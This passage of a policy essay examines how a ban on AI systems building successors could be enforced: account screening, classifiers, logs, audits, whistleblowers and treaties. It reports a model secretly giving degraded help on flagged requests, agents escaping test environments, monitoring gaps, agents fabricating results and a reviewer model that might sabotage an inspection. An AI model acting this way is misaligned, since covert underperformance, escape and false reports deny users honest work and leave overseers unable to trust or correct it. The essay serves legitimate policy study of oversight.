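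The provider could also judge accounts instead of single sessions. A project with 200 sessions that break the ban would set off about 180 alarms at these rates, while an ordinary customer with 200 sessions would set off 0.2 on average. If the provider ignored accounts with fewer than 20 alarms, it would wrongly flag almost no one and still catch the project. The hospital is again the exception, because its sessions are similar and the classifier may make the same mistake in all of them.

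The harm from false alarms depends on how the provider responds to them. Asking for a licence number each time would inconvenience 100,000 people a day. Reporting each alarm to a regulator would be much worse, and the regulator would soon stop reading the reports.

### Who is the customer, and which agent is acting?

Judging use by account works only if the provider knows which accounts belong together. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. Anthropic connected the accounts, but only after many of the exchanges had taken place. A project divided among several providers would be harder to recognize, since each provider would see only part of it. Providers could share warnings, but they are competitors, and their customers might object.

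Identity checks would make false accounts more expensive. Banks already have to verify their customers, and AI providers have begun to do so for sensitive uses. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, only to individuals and organizations it has vetted. Biologists can apply through one programme, and a similar route for cybersecurity was due to follow. A successor ban could work the same way. Licensed developers would register their licences with the provider, which would lift the block on their accounts and keep it for everyone else. A licensed company could still exceed the terms of its licence.

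A cloud company can know who its customer is without knowing whether a person or an agent is using the account. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024. For this purpose, an identifier could be a signed digital tag that names an agent's model, the person or company responsible for the agent, and any other agent that started it. If agent A started agent B, and B then tried to rent chips for a training run, the cloud company would see B's tag and could trace the order back through A to a customer. Scheduler logs, which record who submitted each job, would then be much more informative.

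But an agent that uses its owner's login looks like its owner. For the tags to work, cloud companies would have to require them, and developers would have to prevent their agents from acting without one. Both an email sorter and an agent that builds other agents could carry valid tags, so somebody would still have to examine what each was doing.

### Anthropic's limits on AI research

Anthropic has already tried to block some use of its models for AI development. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its documentation said the model would, without telling the user, give less effective help with requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

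Researchers were furious. Fortune (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who said the "secret sabotage" supported the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Within two days, Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user would see a notice.

In the revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. The classifiers are meant to cover a narrow set of tasks, such as building pretraining pipelines, connecting many chips for training, and designing AI chips. The vast majority of AI research should be unaffected.

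The limit differs from a successor ban in several ways. It applies to a subject, so it treats an engineer who asks one question about a training cluster the same as an agent that runs the whole programme. It would probably miss the small fine-tuning job, the saved helper and the rewritten scaffold. The older model, Opus 4.8, is also not harmless, since it did all the engineering in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, though its research was poor.

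Still, the episode suggests that a provider can screen for part of AI research without blocking most programming. Anthropic's guide for software developers, *Refusals and fallback*, reports that as of September this classifier was among those with few false alarms, though harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Other filters on Fable 5 raised far more false alarms at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the older model. A low rate of false alarms also doesn't show how many forbidden requests get through.

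In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the limit at first because people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to build. A legal ban should still use visible blocks, because a customer who gets a deliberately poor answer cannot tell that a rule applied and so cannot appeal, and a safety researcher might publish results that the provider had secretly made worse.

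Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that the limit restricted the wrong people, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In a thread quoted by Willison, he argued that a company that wants to slow self-improvement, which Howard opposes, should instead bar itself from using the top-ranked model for this work and give others access. His proposal would not stop progress altogether, since the leading company could continue with older models and rivals might overtake it. But he is right that a ban enforced only on customers would not cover the companies most likely to build a more capable successor.

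The same problem arises with outside inspectors. Scher expects that a provider could fairly easily add AI research to the uses it already screens for, but proving to inspectors that the screening covers everything the provider runs would be much harder.

### Models that refuse to build successors

A developer could instead train the model to refuse requests to build agents, by showing it many such requests during fine-tuning and rewarding it for declining. The model would then refuse wherever it ran, including inside the company that made it, unless somebody removed the behavior.

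The model would have to recognize forbidden work, which is as hard for it as for a classifier, and judge claims that the work is licensed. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Checking licences through the provider's account system is safer than relying on the model's judgement.

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers refusal for a different purpose: the United States could use it to reassure rivals that its AI systems would never help to threaten their survival. To deal with what the paper calls the problem of succession, system $n$ would also have to refuse to help create a system $n+1$ that lacked the same guarantee.

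Small chances of failure accumulate along such a chain. If, for illustration, each generation had a 95% chance of passing the guarantee on intact, the guarantee would have a 36% chance of surviving 20 generations. The problem is simpler under a full successor ban, because system $n$ would refuse to build any agent, so no guarantee would have to pass through a series of AI-made systems. But people would still build the next generation and would have to train the refusal into it again.

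*Demonstrating Restraint* also warns that a permanent guarantee would require suppressing developers' ability to change a model's goals, and they may need that ability to correct a dangerous fault. By contrast, anyone with the weights can easily undo ordinary refusal training, so an inspector who had tested a model would also need evidence that nobody had changed it since.

### Lists of approved models

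Scher discusses a stricter form of prevention, in which monitored chips would run only certain models. Regulators could list the forbidden models, or forbid every model above a certain size, but testing cannot reliably show that a model is unable to do AI research. He thinks this difficulty favours a list of approved models, with all others forbidden.

The chip could check a model's fingerprint, a short number calculated from its weights, before running it. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so a model that an AI had secretly fine-tuned would not run on any monitored chip, no matter who made the model or how little computing the training used. The other detection methods handle this case less well.

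However, every harmless fine-tune would also need approval. Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, already hosted more than two million of them in 2025. Regulators would need an automatic way to approve most fine-tunes, which would again require judging what a model can do. Developers could try to make a model safe to approve by filtering its training data, removing particular skills afterwards or training it to refuse, but Scher notes that none of these methods is yet robust. To prevent the development of models that can automate AI research, he also suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. That would also make the model worse at programming, which many customers would notice.

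An agent could rewrite its scaffold without changing the fingerprint of its weights, so a model could become much more capable and still stay on the approved list. Today's chips and software also cannot reliably prove to an outsider which model they are running. The closest precedent is the copy protection that film and music companies use, which Scher points out has a poor record.

### Models that anyone can download

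When someone downloads a model and runs it on their own chips, no provider receives the prompts, checks the account or can add a classifier later. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that users can remove the safeguards from a released model and that the developer cannot recall it.

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind the best closed ones overall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long open models take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Other measurements are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI found that the gap between January and May 2026 averaged four months on an index that combines many tests.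 In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the best open model of October at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

None of these figures measures skill at AI research, so the gap there could be larger or smaller. But AISI's result shows how quickly a capability can become available outside a provider's control. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners because of its hacking skills. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. If AI research follows the same pattern, a provider's restrictions on its newest model would delay determined users by several months. The delay could be valuable if regulators used the time, but the restrictions would not enforce a permanent ban.

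Some companies rent out the chips that downloaded models run on, or offer open models as a service, and the law could require those companies to screen prompts too. Scher cautions that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, since inference needs few chips, and that it would miss secret data centres. Smaller models may not need a data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an August 2025 analysis found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier systems within a year.

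## Can compliance inside AI companies be verified?

The most capable successors would probably be built inside an AI company, with help from models that nobody else can use yet, so checks on customers would miss them. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 ran on unreleased models, as IFP notes, so no customer's account would have revealed them. To enforce a ban inside a company, inspectors would need access to its code, records and staff.

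Scher's June 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions lists 28 mechanisms that could help: eight for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organizations that have declared themselves, five for checking declared chips, and three for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Within each group, he ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, with whistleblowers first for secret projects and code review by AI first for declared organizations. Some of the others are intelligence and police methods, such as sting operations in which an officer pretends to recruit for an illegal project.

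Scher was discussing the draft treaty's research bans, which apply no matter who does the work. Under a successor ban, an inspector who finds a new training method must also determine whether a person or an AI devised it. Records of how the work was done, and people who witnessed it, therefore matter more than they would under the treaty.

### Code and records

In automated code review, an AI reads a company's entire codebase, experiment logs and research documents. It reports only what is relevant to the rule, so human inspectors don't have to see trade secrets. For a successor ban, it could look for scaffolds that start training runs and keep the best result, or for changes to an agent's control logic. It would easily find a rewritten scaffold or a saved helper, because both are text, and it would find the script for a fine-tuning job. It could recognize a new training method but not establish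 whether a person or an AI had the idea, since AI now writes most of the code either way.

Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors have to be sure that the review happens every time it should, and the reviewing AI has to be competent, hard to trick and not trying to sabotage the inspection. The second is especially awkward here because the best code reviewer available may be the company's own newest model, which would then be checking how people and agents built its successor. A model from another company would avoid that conflict but might miss more. Companies already use automated reviewers to look for bugs and security holes, but programmers seldom hide bugs from them on purpose.

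Agents' logs would say more about who did what, since they contain every subagent, every command and every message from a person. To stop a company from editing them later, Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger. A common design gives each entry $e_n$ a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

$H$ is a function that turns any text into a short number, or fingerprint, and gives a completely different number if one letter changes. The company sends its latest fingerprint to the regulator every day. If somebody deletes an entry from March, every later fingerprint will no longer match the regulator's copies. The regulator learns nothing about the contents until it asks to see them.

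A ledger cannot show that the entries were complete or true when the company made them. An agent on an unlogged machine leaves no entry, and an engineer can write up an agent's idea as their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the same limitation. Its members must declare their weapons and give inspectors access to facility records. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, repeatedly revised its declaration after inspectors found gaps, and investigators concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

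### Plans and signatures

A company could also file its research plans in advance. Each project's plan might state the goal, the expected amount of computing and which decisions the agents would make. The company would then learn before starting whether it needed a licence. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations and to leave companies no excuse for deliberate ones, because breaking the rule would require getting around the filing system or benefiting from a regulator's mistake. Filing would suit a whole development programme or a large fine-tuning job, but companies could not file a plan for every subagent.

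Research seldom follows its plan, and agents can abandon their plans early. One agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this. A plan vague enough to remain accurate, such as "the agents will try whatever works", would be useless.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that filing plans in advance changes behaviour. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, two did. Other things also changed over those years, but registration makes it harder to change a trial's goal after seeing the results. Similarly, a company that had declared that agents would run a project could not easily claim afterwards that its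 engineers had done the work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Adding a statement of who designed the run would take little extra work.

Signed attestations cost even less. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly declare that no forbidden research is under way or planned. This would extend the research director's certificate in the draft clause. The head of data could attest to where the training data came from, and the head of computing to which accounts started the jobs. An AI-invented training method leaves almost no trace, so a signed statement from someone who claims to know its origin may be the only evidence of where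 it came from. Scher concedes that attestations would not stop a highly competent cheater.

Someone who signs a false certificate can escape conviction by claiming that subordinates deceived them. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the American law on financial certificates. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A research director could similarly claim to have been deceived by AI agents, which have been known to make up results.

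### Auditors in the building

Auditors who work at the company full time could attend research meetings, choose projects to inspect without warning and ask for their logs the same afternoon. Of the seven test cases, they would have the best chance of noticing a whole programme run by AI, because it would take up many chips while few people seemed to be working on it. They might also notice a training run built largely on an AI's data. They would have no reason to follow individual subagents or small edits to a scaffold.

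Random checks are much better at finding widespread violations than a single hidden one. Suppose auditors examine 100 of a company's 2,000 projects each year. If 20 projects break the ban, the auditors have a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 5%.

Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent. It has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They see daily operations first-hand, which annual auditors cannot, but they can still miss things. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. Resident inspectors had been at the plant while the damage developed. The operator later paid $28 million to settle a criminal case over false statements to the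 commission.

Who pays an auditor can also affect what the auditor reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less.

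Auditors might also not understand what they were looking at. Few people can follow frontier research, and AI companies pay them very well. A regulator would probably have to give its auditors their own AI tools.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

The certificate in the draft clause requires a named person to be able to explain and defend the methods, and interviews are the most direct way to test this. An inspector could ask two researchers separately why they chose a training method and what they tried first. People who developed a method usually remember what failed. If both researchers said only that the agent had recommended the method and the scores looked good, the inspector would learn that they had relied on the agent's judgment, which re-running the training could not reveal.

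A researcher who prepared for the interview by studying the agent's notes would still have to understand the method to answer hard questions, and that understanding is what the certificate is for. Interviews are therefore better suited to a rule that researchers must understand the method than to a rule about who had the idea first, since a rehearsed lie about that might succeed.

There may be few people worth interviewing. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. A note to *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two MIRI researchers, cites his estimate. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a right to interview staff, but this achieves little if staff are afraid to answer. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq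 in late 2002, most of the scientists they approached refused to talk without a government witness or a tape recorder.

Whistleblowers can report things that inspectors did not know to ask about. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering are probably the best way to find secret projects. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. If a company paid a $50 million fine for building an unlicensed successor, the informant would get between $5 million and $15 million, though some employees of frontier developers own shares worth more. The scheme also needs fines to fund the rewards, and the summary of Khanna's bill lists only prison terms as penalties.

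A tip is useful only if the person who receives it understands it. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, warned the SEC several times from 2000 that Bernard Madoff's investment fund was a fraud. The SEC failed to uncover the fraud, and Madoff confessed in December 2008. Congress created the reward programme less than two years later.

Whistleblowing has a more serious weakness for a successor ban, which is that fewer people know about a project when AI does more of the work. If each person who knew about a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 99% with 500 people and 40% with 50. A fully automated programme, which the ban exists to prevent, might need only five people, and the chance would then be about 5%.

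| Act by an AI | Automated code review | Agents' logs | Interviews and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts subagents | Shows only that agents can do so | Show each one | Too routine for anyone to mention |
| Writes a new agent's prompt and tool list | Finds the file, if saved | Show who wrote it | Seldom useful |
| Rewrites its own scaffold | Finds the change | Show who made it | Useful if the agent became much better |
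| Fine-tunes an open model to act autonomously | Finds the script | Show the instruction behind it | Useful if more than one person knew |
| Makes training data or tasks | Finds the program that produced them | Show the source, before anyone mixes the data | The data team would know |
| Invents a training method | Finds the method, not its inventor | Show the idea, if it arose in a logged session | Reveal whether anyone can explain it |
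| Runs a whole development programme | Finds much of it | Show nearly all of it | Useful, but few people may know |

Logs are the strongest evidence if the company cannot omit entries from them. A regulator could use the logs to decide what to ask in interviews, then use the answers to check whether any logs are missing.

### What exists at the end of 2026

SB 53, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the main American law on safety at frontier AI developers. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists its main provisions. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they follow safety standards. Companies and the public can report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects whistleblowers who disclose significant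 dangers to health and safety, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

None of this requires a company to record who built a model. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, so an agent training an unauthorized successor without hurting anyone would probably not count on that ground. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report even July's attack on Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about such episodes comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

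Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December to change this. It would require developers to report losses of control like those of last summer within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which matters for successors because a new model may start work on the next one long before its release. Developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research would have to accept evaluators inside the company. The state would assign the evaluators, which would remove one of the faults that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat. California also passed laws in September 2026 that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*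 (2026).

The federal arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

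Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is harsh but not unfair, since a company can leave without penalty. The accord could still help with a later ban, because auditors who spend 2027 learning how these companies keep records would know what to ask for.

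OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents is closer to what a successor ban would need. Automated systems examine what the agents do and flag suspicious behaviour, so they could partly make up for the lack of human witnesses in an automated programme. METR tested the system and reported gaps in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI’s Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the fixes.

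OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. By late October it covered training, evaluations, internal use and some outside customers, according to Webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). By 18 November it covered all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Agents need tools to start a training run or edit a scaffold, so if OpenAI's account is accurate, its monitoring should now cover most of the seven acts when they happen inside the company. The exception would be a model without tools that writes training data or suggests a method in conversation.

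But the monitors look for misbehaviour, and an agent that trains a successor because its manager asked it to is not misbehaving. Adding a category for such work seems easy, but OpenAI would also have to give outsiders reason to believe the results, which is harder. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI set out how it will disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, and released six reports. However, it wrote the framework itself, and under a ban it would have a reason to leave out cases that broke the law.

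### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

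The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an employee who leaks them may sincerely believe that safety required it. But other employees don't know what the company will treat as a leak, so it is safer for them to tell an evaluator less. That would badly weaken a successor ban, because the facts an inspector needs, such as which training method an agent invented, are often the company's most valuable secrets.

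SB 53 might not help in such a case. It gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. METR, a private nonprofit, is not among those recipients. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed that agents had designed the next model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government. Building a successor is legal today, so there would be no violation to report. A ban would therefore strengthen whistleblowers' position even if it had no whistleblower provisions of its own. Its drafters could also add a provision that lets any employee speak to approved evaluators despite any confidentiality agreement.

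### When governments check each other

A government that audits a company can get a search warrant, seize computers and prosecute people who lie. When governments verify each other's compliance, the government under inspection may itself be cheating, and it controls the police, the courts and access to the building. Scher therefore suggests international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted in advance.

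The Chemical Weapons Convention grants an even stronger power on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power, not even against Syria. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would embarrass itself and invite a demand in return. The procedure would also work poorly for AI, because the host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before it must let them into the site. To protect its secrets, it may also cover equipment and log off its computers. Chemical residues can last through that delay, but a company could delete its agents' logs in seconds. If a foreign government already held the fingerprints from a signed ledger, the ledger would at least reveal that records were missing.

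Nuclear arms treaties relied heavily on satellites and other remote monitoring. From the SALT I agreements of 1972 to New START, which took effect in 2011, the two sides agreed not to interfere with this monitoring. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show who or what designed a training run, so a compute threshold is easier to verify between rivals than a successor ban, which needs logs and interviews. Governments would be most reluctant to give a competitor that kind of access, and they have some reason to fear that inspectors would spy. In 1999, American officials admitted that US spies had worked under cover on United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

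An automated reviewer that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" could reduce the exposure. But the United States would not trust a reviewer that China built alone, and China would suspect an American one of sending Chinese code to the United States. The two countries would have to build it together, or each examine it until satisfied. IFP proposes starting on such problems now, with a consortium that would build a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes using the new US dialogue with China on AI, which could prepare verification measures before either country decides to restrict anything.

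Informants can also help states check each other's compliance, but they run greater risks. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents and admitted that it had loaded biological agents into weapons, something years of inspections had not established. Kamel returned to Iraq the following February and was killed within days. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

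### Surveillance and stolen secrets

Some of these mechanisms could do harm even if the ban were sensible. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices and phone-free secure offices. Article IX goes further, suggesting that inspectors track the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research or who work in "adjacent areas". Since nearly all AI research is adjacent to building agents, that could mean tracking a hospital programmer who trains models to find tumours.

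He also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 other people.

Monitoring can undermine whistleblowing. A company that records every message to prove its compliance can search those records to find out who spoke to a regulator. Whistleblowers would need a reporting channel outside the company's systems, and the law would have to forbid the company from trying to identify them.

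A successor ban has one advantage here because it applies to what AI systems do, and Scher observes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. Inspectors could collect everything that agents write and start, and interview researchers only when something in the logs warranted it. But the logs also contain people's instructions to the agents, and an engineer who asks an agent for help with a letter to a lawyer would not expect an inspector to read it.

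Inspections could also expose a company's secrets to theft. Auditors who can see its weights and training methods are worth bribing or hacking, and they may later want a job with a rival. A regulator can keep the weights on the company's own computers, make auditors wait before joining a competitor, and use software for most of the review. Training methods are harder to protect than weights because an important one may fit on a single page. If an auditor leaked one, whoever received it could test it on eight chips that nobody monitors.

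## What would the ban cost, and would a narrower rule do better?

Enforcing a successor ban would bring surveillance and leaked secrets. The ban itself would also stop useful work and might give an advantage to whoever disobeys it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has given a reason to think the ban may be unnecessary.

### Ordinary programming

Under a literal reading, a programmer whose coding agent starts five subagents would break the ban, and so would anyone who asks an AI for an email sorter. The ban would also forbid much routine work inside AI companies. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei, who describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other, models would build one successor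 after another "without any human intervention and understanding", which Amodei thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

The draft clause exempts subagents and saved helpers, in line with the usual reply that better drafting would solve this problem. Those exemptions make it narrower than the full ban, and someone who wants the full ban could object that every exemption is a loophole. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, mentions an extreme version in *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the government could forbid any use of AI in AI research. A handful of frontier developers could at least understand that rule, but it would be unworkable if it applied to every programmer in the country.

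Having no rule ready could also lead to worse policy. IFP warns that if serious harm occurs, politicians may adopt something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. Leicht (2026) shares this worry in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. But he expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, and he thinks they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a good one.

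### Safety research

Anthropic's agents did much better than two researchers on the problem of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. That work involved training models, so a ban on AI-made changes to weights would have covered it. The ban would not affect safety research that doesn't change weights, such as using an AI to search a finished model for signs of deception or to read agents' logs for misbehaviour. It would mostly hinder research on training methods, which is unfortunate because fixing a badly behaved model usually means training it differently.

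An exemption for safety research would help, but companies could abuse it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects will probably involve both. It suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their computing on safety work and to publish the code and results. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would fund the work itself and then have to give the results to its competitors. The share might start at 5%, low enough that little would be lost if the scheme failed, and rise to 25%.

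A successor ban could use the same condition, letting AI systems train experimental models as long as the company publishes the work. But no company would put its best production code into an experiment it has to publish, so researchers might learn little about the models that matter most. Secret projects could also use the published training methods.

Lifland doubts that companies are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. If he is right, there is less reason to hurry, but AI's help with safety also matters more.

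### Whoever disobeys

*Pacing the Frontier* raises the concern that any company or country that slows down alone will fall behind. A successor ban could make this worse, because violations are hard to see. A company that complied would lose the labour of its agents, while a competitor could secretly keep using its own with only five employees involved.

Between countries, the main worry is China. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI. As AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, so the United States could slow down and still keep its advantage.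 The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal.

Parrack considers several ways this could fail, including weaker export controls and China pooling its computing while American companies do not. If five American companies each held a fifth of the national total, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing as a single Chinese project.

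The argument also works better for a limit or a delay than for a full ban on successors, because it relies on using chips to run AI researchers, which a full ban would forbid. The United States could still use its chips to train models designed by people and to run more agents across the economy, but it would give up much of the advantage that Parrack describes unless China accepted the same ban.

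### Would AI systems hold back on their own?

The usual case for the ban assumes that a capable AI with a goal would try to improve itself, since more ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) replies in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have the same reasons to fear an improved version of itself that people have to fear a more capable AI. He uses "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act. He adds that an AI would probably recognize these reasons before it could build an improved version, and that several such AIs could cooperate to prevent improvement.

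To support the first claim, he imagines an AI that people have trained to make paper clips. Training rewarded it for bending metal, so it came to value bending metal rather than paper clips themselves. It then trains a more capable AI with exactly the same rewards. The new AI finds that casting clips is more efficient, comes to value casting, and competes with its maker for metal. Something like the first AI's mistake, valuing a means instead of the intended goal, has happened in practice. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests with keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

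This argument is plausible for an AI that trains new weights, but much less convincing for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, because the weights stay the same and most of its goals presumably do too. A subagent that stops after ten minutes poses little threat to the agent that started it. The argument also assumes an AI with lasting goals that it acts to protect, but today's agents train other models when asked, as Conitzer's did after a single prompt.

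The second claim depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor, which means making sure the successor shares its maker's goals. Salib considers all six possible orders.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What Salib expects the AI to do | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improve at first, then pause | Moderate |
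| Improve, align, recognize | Improve without pausing | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Wait until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Wait until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improve as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improve as soon as it can | High |

He thinks "recognize, improve, align" is by far the most likely order, because it runs from the easiest ability to the hardest. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a while once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He argues that it would be good news if alignment proved easier than improving AI, since people can already improve AI and so should soon be able to align it.

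The order looks right so far, since GPT-4 could explain the risk in 2024, before models were much good at AI research. But progress has not levelled off, and models now do a great deal of that research. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests point to faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent change of pace as of August.

Salib could fairly answer that his prediction concerns AI systems that decide for themselves, while people order the present work. But people would also order most of the projects that a successor ban would cover. Salib concedes that people could push AI well beyond human ability, for example by running millions of human-level AIs together. He adds in a footnote that they might improve AI with narrower systems unaware of their own goals, and he calls this a serious danger.

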